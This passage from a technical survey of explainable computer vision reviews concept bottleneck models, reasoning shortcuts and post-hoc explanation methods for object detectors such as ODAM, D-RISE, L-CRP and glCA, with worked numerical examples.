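Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, used BDD-OIA to test a model whose concept layer combines the 21 labelled concepts with others learned without labels. They report that this model predicted better than an ordinary CBM, and that the extra concepts were useful for choosing actions. The extra concepts have no names, so their contribution to an action is harder to explain. Sawada and Nakamura use heat maps to show where concepts are in the image. In their example, the maps cover the right areas, but a heat map does not separate one pedestrian from the next.

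A more recent model comes closer to giving each object its own share of the decision. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, start from written descriptions of the scenes by GPT-4V, a model that takes images and text. They collect the ten kinds of object that the descriptions mention most often and give their names to Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from words. The rest of the model works as follows:

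1. Each detected object becomes a token, a vector of 256 numbers. The model uses 80 tokens per scene.
2. Attention layers mix the object tokens with one another and with features of the whole scene.
3. A classifier gives every token a score for every action.
4. For each action, the model averages the 16 highest object scores. It does something similar with the written descriptions but keeps only the best one.
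5. The action's score is 0.8 times the object average plus 0.2 times the score of the best description.

Each selected object therefore contributes 0.8/16 = 0.05 of its own score. If a pedestrian's token scores 6 for "stop", it adds 0.3. Unlike Xu and colleagues' selector, this calculation gives separate credit for each action. But the second step has already mixed the tokens, so a pedestrian's score may partly come from a traffic light. The credit is also for an action, not a named concept, so it shows that the pedestrian counted towards "stop" but not which of its properties did.

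With only the last frame, the model reached an F1 of 0.750 on actions, compared with 0.734 for Xu and colleagues' model. With 15 frames it reached 0.762. Hu and colleagues give examples of the explanations but do not measure how often they are right. Part of the text branch is trained on GPT-4V's judgement of which descriptions fit a known action. This encourages the model to give plausible reasons whether or not it used them.

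Evaluating the explanations on BDD-OIA would be difficult. Hu and colleagues note that the dataset has no boxes for the objects behind an explanation and that some of its explanation labels are wrong. In one example, the label is "traffic light is green", but no traffic light is visible.

### Slots with few concept labels

Rendered scenes avoid this problem because the software that draws them records every object's properties. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) uses such scenes from CLEVR to test how many concept labels a slot model needs. Its model, SlotVAE, divides an image among ten slots and describes each slot with separate groups of numbers for position, presence, shape, colour, size and material. It learns by reconstructing all the images and predicting the properties of objects in the few that have labels.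 It then discards slots that probably contain no object and converts the rest into statements such as "object 3 is red".

| Images with concept labels | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| 5% | 80.8% | 44.5% | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| 15% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 97.4% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% |

CLEVR has eight colours, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and training with 1% of the labels (700 images) barely improves on that. Errors accumulate when a rule needs several properties of one object. If the errors were independent, all four properties would be right for 11% of objects with 1% of the labels, 61% with 15%, and 81% with all of them.

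A separate program then learns rules from the statements. Popper, one of the programs tested, can express "there is an object that is large, red and a sphere", in which all three properties must belong to the same object. Given perfect statements, Popper scored an F1 of 1.0 on this rule, while a decision tree reached only 0.377. The decision tree may have lost the information about which properties belonged together, as OCB does when it adds its crops' scores. But keeping objects separate did not help Popper with "exactly two metal objects", a rule it could not express. Popper scored 0 on that rule, while the decision tree solved it perfectly.

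### The right object for the wrong reason

A classifier can learn the wrong rule even when it has the correct concepts for every object. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) studies this problem with CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of rendered scenes designed to expose it. Rules about the objects in a scene determine its class, but some shapes and colours occur together in the training images and not in the test images.

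If a class requires a large cube and every large cube in its training images is grey, a classifier may rely on "grey" and ignore "cube". A heat map would highlight the cube whichever property the classifier used, so it would look right despite the mistake. Concept scores with credits for each object could reveal the mistake, because "grey" would receive a large share of the credit.

Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, used this dataset to test a successor to SlotVAE. They call it D-OCB, for Dynamic Orthogonal Concept Bottleneck, and it is unrelated to OCB. It discourages overlap between the numbers for different concepts, such as shape and colour, and during training it moves capacity from concepts it already predicts well to those it predicts badly. A separate logic program receives the finished concepts, so errors in the class label never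 change them. The table gives results for the version of CLEVR-Hans with three classes:

| Model | Concept labels | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | None | 100.0% | 70.3% |
| Stammer and colleagues' concept model | 100% | 98.5% | 81.7% |
| The same model after feedback on its explanations | 100% | 100.0% | 91.3% |
| αILP, a logic-based model | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
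| D-OCB with DINOv2 features | 1% | 72.8% | 71.2% |
| D-OCB with DINOv2 features | 5% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| D-OCB with its own convolutional network | 1% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

The second row shows that a model given labels for every concept can still lose 17 points when the colours change. Feedback on the explanations removed about half of that loss, which is good evidence that explanations based on objects and concepts can help people correct a model.

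D-OCB needed concept labels for only about 450 images to reach 97.0%. A small difference between training and test accuracy, which its designers also emphasise, can be misleading. With 1% of the labels and a convolutional network, the difference is under one point because the model is close to guessing on both sets. The designers attribute D-OCB's robustness to training the concepts separately from the rules. This cannot be the only way to achieve it, because αILP, which they describe as trained end to end, lost no accuracy on the test images.

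All slot results on scenes with several objects come from rendered images. Both 2026 papers also test real photographs, but these are close-ups of skin with a single lesion each, so they can show whether a model recognises a diagnosis but not whether it assigns properties to the right object.

The skin images provide some evidence against slots. With 75% of the labels, SlotVAE named the right diagnosis 90.0% of the time with one slot and 76.5% with two, although with 1% of the labels two slots did better, at 67.7% compared with 49.5%. For the rule "melanoma on the back", the only model to reach an F1 of about 0.9 described the whole image with one vector. A possible explanation, suggested in the SlotVAE paper, is that the lesion's place on the body is a property of the whole picture, which slots divide up.

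Colours may be especially hard to identify outside CLEVR. After further training on rendered objects with textured surfaces, SlotVAE identified 91% of shapes but only 22% of colours. Training on textured objects first and plain ones afterwards gave about 90% accuracy for all properties.

### Crops as a check on a detector

Per-object concepts can also serve a different purpose, which is to check whether a detector's box contains what the detector claims. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, built a monitor for this purpose:

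1. Cut out a box that the detector has marked "person" or "car" and resize it.
2. Convert the crop into a map of edges that depends little on colour and lighting.
3. Compute scores for ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars.
4. Predict the class from these ten scores.
5. Raise an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's category.

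Here the concepts clearly belong to one box, because the CBM receives nothing else. An engineer who gets an alarm can see, for instance, that the crop scored low on "wheel" and "door". With the edge map, the monitor cannot use concepts such as "red", but it performs far better in poor conditions. In artificial fog, it recognised 84.7% of people, while a CBM without the edge map recognised 34.6%. On clear images, the monitor did about two points worse with the edge map.

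Keser and colleagues trained the monitor on a dataset with labelled parts and applied it unchanged to a detector's boxes on COCO. They counted a box as hallucinated if it overlapped no annotated object of its category. The monitor caught only 4% of hallucinated people and 12% of hallucinated cars, and most of its alarms were false. They inspected more than 50 of the missed cases, and most were errors in COCO's annotations, such as real people without a box. The true detection rate could therefore be higher, but the experiment does not show by how much.

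They also tested the monitor on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, with a different detector. This time a false positive was any box that fitted no annotated object closely enough:

| Boxes checked | Monitor | False positives caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Unchanged | 7% | 96% |
| Cars | Trained further on KITTI | 56% | 81% |
| Pedestrians | Unchanged | 1% | 83% |
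| Pedestrians | Trained further on KITTI | 95% | 72% |

Further training made the monitor much more useful. Some errors are still hard to detect from a crop, because when a box shows only half a car, the box may be misplaced or a tree may be hiding the other half.

The further training also raises a doubt about the explanations. For KITTI, Keser and colleagues labelled each box only as a false positive or not, and they report no accuracy for the ten parts after this training. The better detection rate doesn't show whether the unit named "wheel" still responds to wheels or now responds to whatever marks a badly placed box.

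### Right labels from wrong concepts

Researchers call this problem a reasoning shortcut. The model predicts the right labels by applying a correct rule to concepts that do not match their names. Marconato, Teso, Vergari and Passerini analysed it in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). CLEVR-Hans tests for a different mistake, in which the model has correct concepts but uses a wrong rule, such as relying on "grey" instead of "cube".

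Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The model knows this rule and has to learn the two concepts from images labelled only "stop" or "go". It could learn them the wrong way round:

| Scene | Correct scores (red light, pedestrian) | Swapped scores | Label from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Go |
| Red light only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Stop |
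| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Stop |

The swapped model's explanation for stopping at a red light would be "pedestrian". Because the model gets every label right, neither its training error nor its test accuracy would reveal the problem.

Swapping is one of 27 ways of assigning scores that produce perfect labels, and only one of the 27 is correct. The scene with neither must get the scores 0, 0, because any other pair would give "stop". Each of the other three scenes can get any of the three remaining pairs, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments.

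BDD-OIA allows many such shortcuts. It lists six reasons to stop, and if any one of them is enough, the six names can be assigned to the six concepts in 720 ways without changing any "stop" label. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes the dataset among its tests. Xu and colleagues' model scored 0.734 on actions but only 0.422 on explanations, and 0.208 when every explanation counted equally. This gap is a warning, but it does not demonstrate a reasoning shortcut, because the model does not derive its actions from its explanations. Wrong labels also lower the explanation scores, as do rare phrases such as "No lane on the left", which occurs only 150 times.

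The slot experiments show more clearly how little a good result can reveal about the concepts. With 1% of the labels, Popper found the rule "contains a yellow sphere" even though SlotVAE named the right colour for only 21.8% of objects. The designers explain that the shapes gave Popper enough information.

In the D-OCB experiments, Tiwari and colleagues also tested a simpler slot model with 1% of the labels. Its colour accuracy was 12.1%, no better than guessing, but with a logic program on top it still averaged 95.9% accuracy over five rules, three of which mention colours. D-OCB itself, with a colour accuracy of 36.7%, averaged 93.9%. This may be partly because few scenes contain, for example, a large red metal cube, so a model that always answers "no" would usually be right. The results show that a model can be accurate on rules about colours without recognising colours reliably. They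 are not examples of reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because the models did not learn their concepts from the rules' labels.

### How scoring objects separately affects shortcuts

Scoring each object separately rules out some shortcuts. In the example above, a whole-image model can treat an image with both the light and the pedestrian as a new kind of scene and give it any scores that produce "stop". A per-object model must instead combine its separate scores for the light and the pedestrian.

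Assume that the model gives the same scores to all objects of one kind, and that a concept counts as present in the image if any object has it. Objects that are neither red lights nor pedestrians must get 0, 0. Red lights and pedestrians can each get any of the other three pairs, so the number of assignments with perfect labels falls from 27 to 3 × 3 = 9. These nine still include the swap, which separating objects cannot prevent because a red light and a pedestrian both lead to the label "stop".

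Further labels help more. Suppose each image also has the label "warn" if it contains a pedestrian, and the model computes "warn" from the "pedestrian" score alone. Red lights must then get 1, 0, which rules out the swap. A pedestrian can still get either 0, 1 or 1, 1, which means that the model might report a red light wherever it finds a pedestrian. Correct concept labels for a single pedestrian settle the matter:

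| Labels available in training | Whole-image scores | Per-object scores |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 27 | 9 |
| "Stop" and "warn" | 4 | 2 |
| "Stop", "warn" and the concepts of one pedestrian with no red light in view | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the whole-image model can still give wrong scores to scenes with both, because the labelled example contained only a pedestrian. With per-object scoring, one concept label applies to every scene that contains the same kind of object. Real pedestrians vary, so real models need more than one label, but this sharing may partly explain why D-OCB needed so few.

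The reduction from 27 to 9 depends on the model scoring each object from that object alone. In the models of Xu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, every object's features also contain information about the scene. Such a model could score a pedestrian differently when a red light is nearby, so it would have some of the flexibility of a whole-image model.

Another way to avoid reasoning shortcuts is to keep the labels from influencing the concepts. OCB does this by using CLIP's scores unchanged, and D-OCB does it by training its concepts before the rules. Training on the labels then cannot shift the "wheel" score towards whatever helps predict them. The score can still be wrong from the start, and correct labels would not reveal that error either.

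## Explaining one detection after training

The classifiers described so far take a detector's boxes as given. An engineer may instead want to know why a trained detector drew a box around the red car in image P and labeled it "car" with a confidence of 0.93. Most detectors have no concept layer, so the engineer has to work out the explanation from the detector's internal calculations after training. Some methods show where the evidence for the box is, and others identify the concepts that the detector used.

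### Starting from one box's score

A detector scores every category for every candidate box, so a single photograph can have thousands of "car" scores. An explanation of one detection starts from exactly one of them. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, write the starting signal for box k and category y as:

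R(b, c) = f_c(x) if b = k and c = y, and 0 otherwise

Here b indexes the boxes, c indexes the categories, and f_c(x) is the box's score for category c. The method sets every other output to zero, so it traces only this score back through the network. Gradient-based methods do the equivalent by differentiating one box's score.

Detections differ from image labels in two other ways. A box has four coordinates, and an engineer may want to know why the detector placed an edge of the box where it did. A detector can miss an object. The object then has no final box, so it is not obvious which score to explain.

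### Separate weights for each place

Grad-CAM can start from one box's score, but its map tends to highlight every object of the same category. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, trace this problem to its single weight per channel, α_k, which applies everywhere in the feature map. Their method, ODAM (Object Detector Activation Maps), keeps a separate weight for every cell:

Grad-CAM: map_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A^k_ij)

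ODAM: map_ij = ReLU(Σ_k w^k_ij·A^k_ij), where w^k = Φ(∂Y/∂A^k)

Y is the box's score and A^k is channel k of the feature map. Φ is a slight blur, needed because gradients for single cells are noisy. The amount of blur depends on the object's size.

A much simplified version of image P shows the difference. Suppose the feature map has only two cells, one on the red car and one on the blue van, and two channels, one for wheels and one for red surfaces. The invented gradients below are of the "car" score for the car's box.

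| | Value at the car | Value at the van | Gradient at the car | Gradient at the van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel channel | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Red channel | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which gives weights of 0.4 for wheels and 0.05 for red. Its map is 0.4 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.3 at the car and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 at the van, so the van looks almost as important as the car. ODAM without its blur gives 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.3 at the car and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 at the van.

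Y can also be one of the box's coordinates. Zhao and Chan found that maps for the category mostly highlight the centre of the object, while maps for the coordinates highlight its outer parts. For some misplaced boxes around surfboards, the map for the right edge highlighted a person's leg or the horizon, which suggests that these features caused the error.

ODAM needs the image, the detector's weights and the chosen prediction, and takes about 2 milliseconds per map. Zhao and Chan tested it on Faster R-CNN, the transformer-based detector DETR, and one-stage detectors, which predict boxes from the feature map without extracting features for each region. The maps for the same object often differed between detectors, even when all of them detected it with high confidence.

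### Hiding parts of the image

Gradients are available only to someone who has the detector's weights. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, describe D-RISE, a method that needs only the detector's outputs:

1. Make a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, and keep each cell with a probability of 0.5. Enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Repeat this to get 5,000 masks.
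2. Hide parts of the image with each mask and run the detector on the result.
3. In each masked image, find the candidate box most similar to the detection being explained.
4. Add up the masks, weighted by these similarities.

A place gets a high value if the detection tends to survive when that place is visible. The similarity between the original detection t and a candidate j is a product:

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(P_t, P_j) × O_j

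P is the list of category probabilities, and O_j is the detector's estimate that the box contains any object. D-RISE leaves out O_j for detectors that do not compute it. Suppose one mask hides mainly road, and the best candidate has an IoU of 0.9 with the car's box, a cosine of 0.95 and an O_j of 0.9. The mask's weight is then 0.77. If another mask hides the wheels and the three values fall to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, its weight is 0.24. One low value makes the weight low because the factors are multiplied, but the final map does not show whether hiding the wheels affected the box's position or its category.

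D-RISE took Petsiuk and colleagues about 70 seconds per image on a graphics processor with YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. One set of runs covers all the detections in an image, but D-RISE is still far slower than ODAM, which would need about 40 milliseconds for 20 detections. D-RISE has the advantage that it can also explain a box the detector did not return. A user can draw a box around a missed car, label it "car" and see which parts of the image bring candidates closer to it.

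The grid limits how much detail the map can show. In an image 640 pixels wide, each of the 16 columns covers 40 pixels, which is wider than the 32-pixel object in the earlier example. Petsiuk and colleagues tried finer grids, but the maps were more speckled because finer grids need more masks. The similarity measure is also weak when the detector has only one category, because the category probabilities then do little to tell candidates apart. Zhao and Chan found that D-RISE performed very poorly on a dataset that contains only people.

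A newer approach replaces random masks with a search. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, divide an image into 50 or 100 regions and look for the order in which adding them to an empty image restores the detection soonest. The search also favours regions whose removal from the full image weakens the detection. A simple greedy search tests every remaining region at each step, so ranking 100 regions takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 tests. PhaseWin proceeds in phases:

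1. Test all the remaining regions once and accept the best.
2. Drop regions that add almost nothing, and put those of middling value aside for the next phase.
3. Retest only the most promising regions, and accept the good ones until the gains become small.

Under certain assumptions about how the evidence is distributed, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of regions, not its square. Gu and colleagues applied PhaseWin to Grounding DINO and to Florence-2, a vision-language model that can also locate objects, and compared it with ODAM and other methods. They report that it is nearly as accurate as greedy search and needs much less computation. For image classification with CLIP and 50 regions, it ran the model 872 times on average, compared with 1,736 for greedy search. It scored 0.80 for how quickly the added regions restored the answer, compared with 0.82 for greedy search.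 Like ODAM and D-RISE, PhaseWin shows which regions matter but does not identify any property in them.

### Heat on neighbouring objects

ODAM's maps can still spread onto neighbouring objects, especially in crowds. Zhao and Chan measure this leakage with an index that divides the heat inside the other objects' boxes by the heat inside all objects' boxes, including that of the object being explained. In the two-cell example, the index would be 0.3/2.6 = 12% for ODAM and 1.2/2.5 = 48% for Grad-CAM. They calculated it for COCO and CrowdHuman, a dataset with an average of 22.6 people per image.

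| Method | COCO, boxes | COCO, outlines | CrowdHuman, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 77.0% | 72.7% | 91.4% |
| D-RISE | 71.0% | 66.3% | 95.3% |
| ODAM | 34.8% | 19.5% | 56.9% |
| ODAM after training against leakage | 34.1% | 18.7% | 51.3% |

Overlapping boxes inflate the index. If two people's boxes overlap, heat on one person also counts as leaked where it falls inside the other's box. On COCO, replacing boxes with outlines reduces ODAM's index from 34.8% to 19.5%. The problem is probably worse in CrowdHuman, where boxes cover a person's whole body even if someone else hides most of it. So the 56.9% does not mean that more than half of the heat lies on the wrong people.

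To reduce leakage, Zhao and Chan add two terms to the detector's training. They compute a heat map for every candidate box that matches a real object, and for each object they choose the map H_best of the box that fits it most closely. The terms are:

L_con = Σ −log cos(H_best, H_n), over other boxes n on the same object

L_sep = Σ −log(1 − cos(H_best, H_m)), over boxes m on different objects

The first term penalises different maps for the same object, and the second penalises similar maps for different objects. The second term adds 0.69 if the maps for the red car and the blue van have a cosine of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the cosine is 0.1.

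This training reduced the index on CrowdHuman from 56.9% to 51.3% but hardly changed it on COCO. It also helped viewers only slightly. In a test with 150 heat maps from CrowdHuman, people drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. They were right 94.0% of the time with ordinary ODAM maps and 94.7% after the additional training, a difference of one map. Their average confidence rose from 4.6 to 4.8 out of 5.

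The detector's accuracy stayed almost the same, but its maps became slightly less faithful to its calculations. In a test that adds pixels to an empty image in the map's order of importance, the score (higher is better) fell from 50.3 to 46.7. Zhao and Chan suggest a trade-off between separating objects and faithfulness, because a map that separates objects perfectly cannot show any use of context.

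Leakage is therefore not always an error in the explanation. In the two-cell example, the van contributes 0.3 to the score of the car's box, and a map without heat on the van would omit this contribution. The additional training changes the detector, so it cannot improve the explanation of a detector already in use.

Heat maps can also help determine whether two boxes show the same object. Zhao and Chan modified non-maximum suppression to keep two overlapping boxes if their heat maps are very different. They tested a one-stage detector on people in CrowdHuman whose boxes overlapped another person's by an IoU of more than 0.5. Without the additional training, the modified procedure raised the share of these people detected from 61.6% to 72.1%, but it also produced more false alarms. With the training, the share reached 75.1%.

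### Concepts behind one detection

L-CRP, the method that Dreyer and colleagues developed, divides a detection's score among the channels of a layer and treats each channel as a concept. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through a network and divides it at each unit:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j)·R_j

R_j is the relevance that unit j has received, z_ij is what unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j, and z_j is the sum of all such contributions. If j has a relevance of 2 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. L-CRP uses the rule as follows:

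1. Run the detector, choose one box and category, and use that score as the starting relevance.
2. Pass the relevance back to a chosen layer.
3. Add up the relevance of each channel over all positions. This gives the channel's share of the score.
4. To locate one channel's evidence, set the relevance of all the other channels in that layer to zero and continue back to the pixels.
5. To name the channel, collect the images in which it was most relevant and look for what they have in common.

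The two-cell example shows how this result relates to ODAM's. Suppose the "car" score is simply the sum of each value times its gradient. The four products are then:

| | Car cell | Van cell | Total for the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel channel | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Red channel | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Total for the cell** | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

The usual conversion turns a score of 2.6 into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−2.6) = 0.93. ODAM adds up the channels within each cell, so its heat map is the bottom row. L-CRP adds up the cells within each channel, so its concept relevances are the last column. L-CRP attributes 92% of the score to wheels and 8% to red surfaces. Restricting the relevance to the wheel channel shows that 2.1 of that channel's 2.4 points come from the car and 0.3 from the van. In a real detector the layers above are not linear, so the two methods' results would not agree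 this neatly.

A channel's relevance to a detection is different from its activation. The wheel channel has a value of 3 on both vehicles, although the van's wheels hardly affect this box. Dreyer and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of several giraffes. A channel for spotted skin was active on all of them, but most of its relevance for one detection lay on the giraffe being detected. The researchers also switched off channels one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and the detection's score fell faster when they ranked channels by relevance than by activation.

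L-CRP needs the detector's weights but no concept labels, and it takes a few seconds per detection. Dreyer and colleagues applied it to the one-stage detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 and used it to measure how much detections depend on the background.

Interpreting the channels takes more effort. With one version of LRP, 80% of the relevance came from 18% of the channels in YOLOv6 and 42% of those in YOLOv5. In a layer of 512 channels, 18% is about 90 channels to inspect and name. A channel can also have more than one meaning. Dreyer and colleagues found one that responded to wave-like textures in blankets, feathers and water, so its name has to depend on the category of the detection.

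### Testing one box for a chosen concept

Users who already have a concept in mind can test for it with one of Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors instead of searching through the channels. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, adapt these vectors to detectors:

1. Train a concept vector v as Kim and colleagues do, but on the detector's activations in one layer and with pictures of other concepts in place of random ones.
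2. Run the detector on the image to be explained and choose a box.
3. Calculate the gradient of that box's category score Y with respect to the same layer.
4. Multiply the two: sensitivity = v·∇Y.

A positive result means that a small change in the direction of the concept would raise the box's score, but the concept may be absent. The vector needs training only once per concept and layer, and each box then requires one backward pass. Mikriukov and colleagues applied the method to the one-stage detectors YOLOv5 and SSD, and to Faster R-CNN.

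A concept vector is useful only if it comes out roughly the same each time. Mikriukov and colleagues trained vectors for "head", "torso" and "legs" 15 times each. They multiplied two averages: how well the vectors recognised the concept in new pictures (F1) and how closely vectors from different runs agreed (cosine similarity). The results for one layer of SSD were:

| Form of the vector | Recognition | Agreement between runs | Product |
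|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per channel | 0.962 | 0.945 | 0.909 |
| One weight per position | 0.421 | 0.730 | 0.307 |
| One weight per channel and position | 0.891 | 0.580 | 0.517 |

The vectors in the last row recognised the concepts well but pointed in very different directions from run to run, so they could give different sensitivities for the same box. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend one weight per channel in most cases, and at least 40 to 60 example pictures for each concept. In early layers, where gradients are less stable, they advise averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image. They used 50 copies, which makes the calculation correspondingly slower.

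With one weight per channel, the method averages the gradient over all positions, as Grad-CAM does. In the two-cell example, the averages are 0.4 for the wheel channel and 0.05 for the red channel. Suppose the vector for "tail light", which is round and red, is (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity of the car's box is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.35. This number measures how the score would change if every position, including those on the van, became slightly more like a tail light. It is computed for one box but does not show which object's features affected that box.

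Explaining a missed object takes another step, because gradients must be computed from a score. Mikriukov and colleagues keep the detector's raw candidate boxes, before it removes any for low confidence or overlap. The user marks the missing object, and the method starts from the category score of the candidate with the highest IoU with that object. If the detector deleted the red car's box because it overlapped the van's, the original candidate is still available. The method works less well if no candidate lies close to the object, since it would then explain a poorly fitting box. D-RISE has a similar difficulty, because its weights would all be low.

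### Locating a chosen concept

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, combine concept vectors with LRP to show where in the image a chosen concept affected a detection. Their method, global-to-local Concept Attribution (glCA), works in four steps:

1. Train a vector for a concept such as "wheel" on labelled images.
2. Start from one detection's category score and pass its relevance back to the layer of the vector.
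3. Project the relevance onto the concept vector, which is meant to filter out everything else.
4. Pass the result back to the pixels.

The explanation can also start from a group of detections or the detector's whole output. For "wheel" in one layer of SSD, ordinary LRP highlighted entire vehicles, while glCA concentrated on the wheels. Once the vector is trained, an explanation takes only one forward and one backward pass. The method does not depend on RoI features, since Motzkus and colleagues used it with SSD as well as Faster R-CNN.

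The projection can overstate a concept's relevance. In the two-cell example, the relevance at the car is 2.1 for wheels and 0.2 for red. Projecting it onto the "tail light" vector gives 0.8 × 2.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.8, almost all of it from the wheel channel. The detector may not have used a tail light, but the wheel and tail light concepts share a channel, so evidence for one partly counts as evidence for the other. Comparing several concepts on the same detection would make this easier to notice. The projected values also do not add up to the original score, so unlike L-CRP's values, they are not shares of it.

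Motzkus and colleagues compared three ways of training the vector, and none was best for every concept. Net2Vec, which learns from outlines of the concept, usually located it most accurately but favoured large examples. PatCAV changed less from layer to layer but also highlighted other parts of the object and the background. When they sorted images by how strongly detections used "wheel", images with similar values tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation on the same type of vehicle. They therefore doubt that the vectors represent wheels in general. A low value for "wheel" on the red car could mean that the detector did not use the car's wheels, or that those wheels look unlike the ones the vector captures.

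They also used glCA to show that some detections of people draw on surfboards, skis and stop signs. A user has to think of "surfboard" before testing for it with glCA, whereas L-CRP could reveal such a concept without the user naming it first.

### Concepts in a detector's object vectors

Sparse autoencoders also find concepts without labels, and they avoid the assumption that each channel is one concept. Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, a software framework for safety tests, apply one to Grounding DINO. The last part of this detector, its decoder, keeps a separate vector for each proposed object and refines it over several layers. The autoencoder rewrites such a vector x as a combination of a few learned directions:

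z = TopK(E(x)), x̂ = D(z)

The encoder E turns x into a longer list of numbers, and TopK sets all but the K largest to zero. The decoder D then approximates x from the remaining numbers. Each position in the list is a unit with its own direction. Unlike the words that SpLiCE uses in OCB, these units have no names, so Nandigramwar and colleagues labelled each one by hand after looking at the 64 objects in COCO's validation images that activated it most.

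In the fourth decoder layer, Nandigramwar and colleagues found units for kinds of animal, parts of objects and people playing outdoors. Another unit responded strongly to boxes containing hands. It was often active when the detector predicted "knife" or "cell phone", sometimes when the object was unclear or absent. The researchers suggest that the detector may use hands as a shortcut for detecting things people hold.

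The hand unit's activity is only correlated with the "cell phone" prediction. Hands often hold phones, so the unit could be active without causing the prediction. Setting the unit to zero and checking whether the "cell phone" score falls would test this directly. *BlueGlass* includes a component for changing a model's internal values in this way. For the red car, the autoencoder would also list the active units, perhaps "wheel" and "vehicle front", but finding how much each added to the 0.93 would take further calculation.

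Training the autoencoder takes time and many stored vectors, but describing a new detection afterwards takes little compute. The method needs a vector for each object, which Grounding DINO provides without RoIAlign. A one-stage convolutional detector doesn't provide a vector for each object, so the method would have to use the cells of its feature map instead. Even in Grounding DINO, the vector for one box may contain information about other objects, because the decoder's attention layers exchange information between the vectors.

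### Choosing a method and a layer

| Method | What it returns | What the user supplies besides the image | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | Heat map for a category or a coordinate | A predicted box | Weights |
| D-RISE | Heat map for category and position together | Any box and category | Outputs only |
| PhaseWin | Ranking of image regions | A detection and a division into regions | Outputs only |
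| L-CRP | Relevance and location of each channel | A predicted box, and names for the channels | Weights |
| Per-box concept sensitivity | One number per concept | Example pictures and a box, which may mark a missed object | Weights |
| glCA | Location of one concept's evidence | Labelled concept images and one or more detections | Weights |
| Sparse autoencoder | List of active units for one object | Many stored object vectors, and names for the units | Internal vectors |

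None of these methods requires RoI features, but with a two-stage detector a score can be explained from either the feature map of the whole image or the features under the box. Zhao and Chan use the features under the box in Faster R-CNN when they need maps for all candidates at once, because they can then compute the maps in one batch. But a map drawn on RoI features covers only the inside of the box. If the red car's "car" score depended partly on the road beside it, the map could not show heat there, even though information about the road may have entered the features inside the box.

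## Whether an object's concepts come from that object

A high "red" score computed from the box around a car describes the car only if the score depends mainly on the car's own pixels. Taking features from the box doesn't guarantee this. In image Q, which shows a blue car and a red van, the van could raise the "red" score of the car's box even if the two boxes don't overlap.

### How outside pixels reach the features in a box

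RoIAlign determines which cells of the feature map a model uses for an object, but each cell depends on a window of the image, called its receptive field, which can be larger than the object's box. In a convolutional network, a layer with filters k cells wide widens this window by (k − 1)·j pixels, where j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells at the layer's input.

VGG-16, one of the backbones in Girshick's experiments, has 13 convolutional layers with filters 3 cells wide. Between them are four pooling layers, each 2 cells wide, which increase the distance from 1 pixel to 2, 4, 8 and finally 16. Starting from a single pixel and adding up the layers for each distance gives the width of the window:

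1 + 5 + 10 + 28 + 56 + 96 = 196 pixels

The car in the earlier example runs from x = 100 to x = 260. A cell at its centre depends on pixels from about 82 to 278, so even it takes in about 18 pixels on either side of the car. An object 32 pixels square fills less than 3% of a window this size. Pixels near the middle of the window usually have more influence than those at the edge, so the surroundings have some effect, but less than their area suggests. In newer networks such as ResNet-50, the window covers most or all of the image, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*.

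In a vision transformer, one layer of global attention is enough to connect every patch with every other. The layer computes a weighted average for each patch i:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij·v(x_j)

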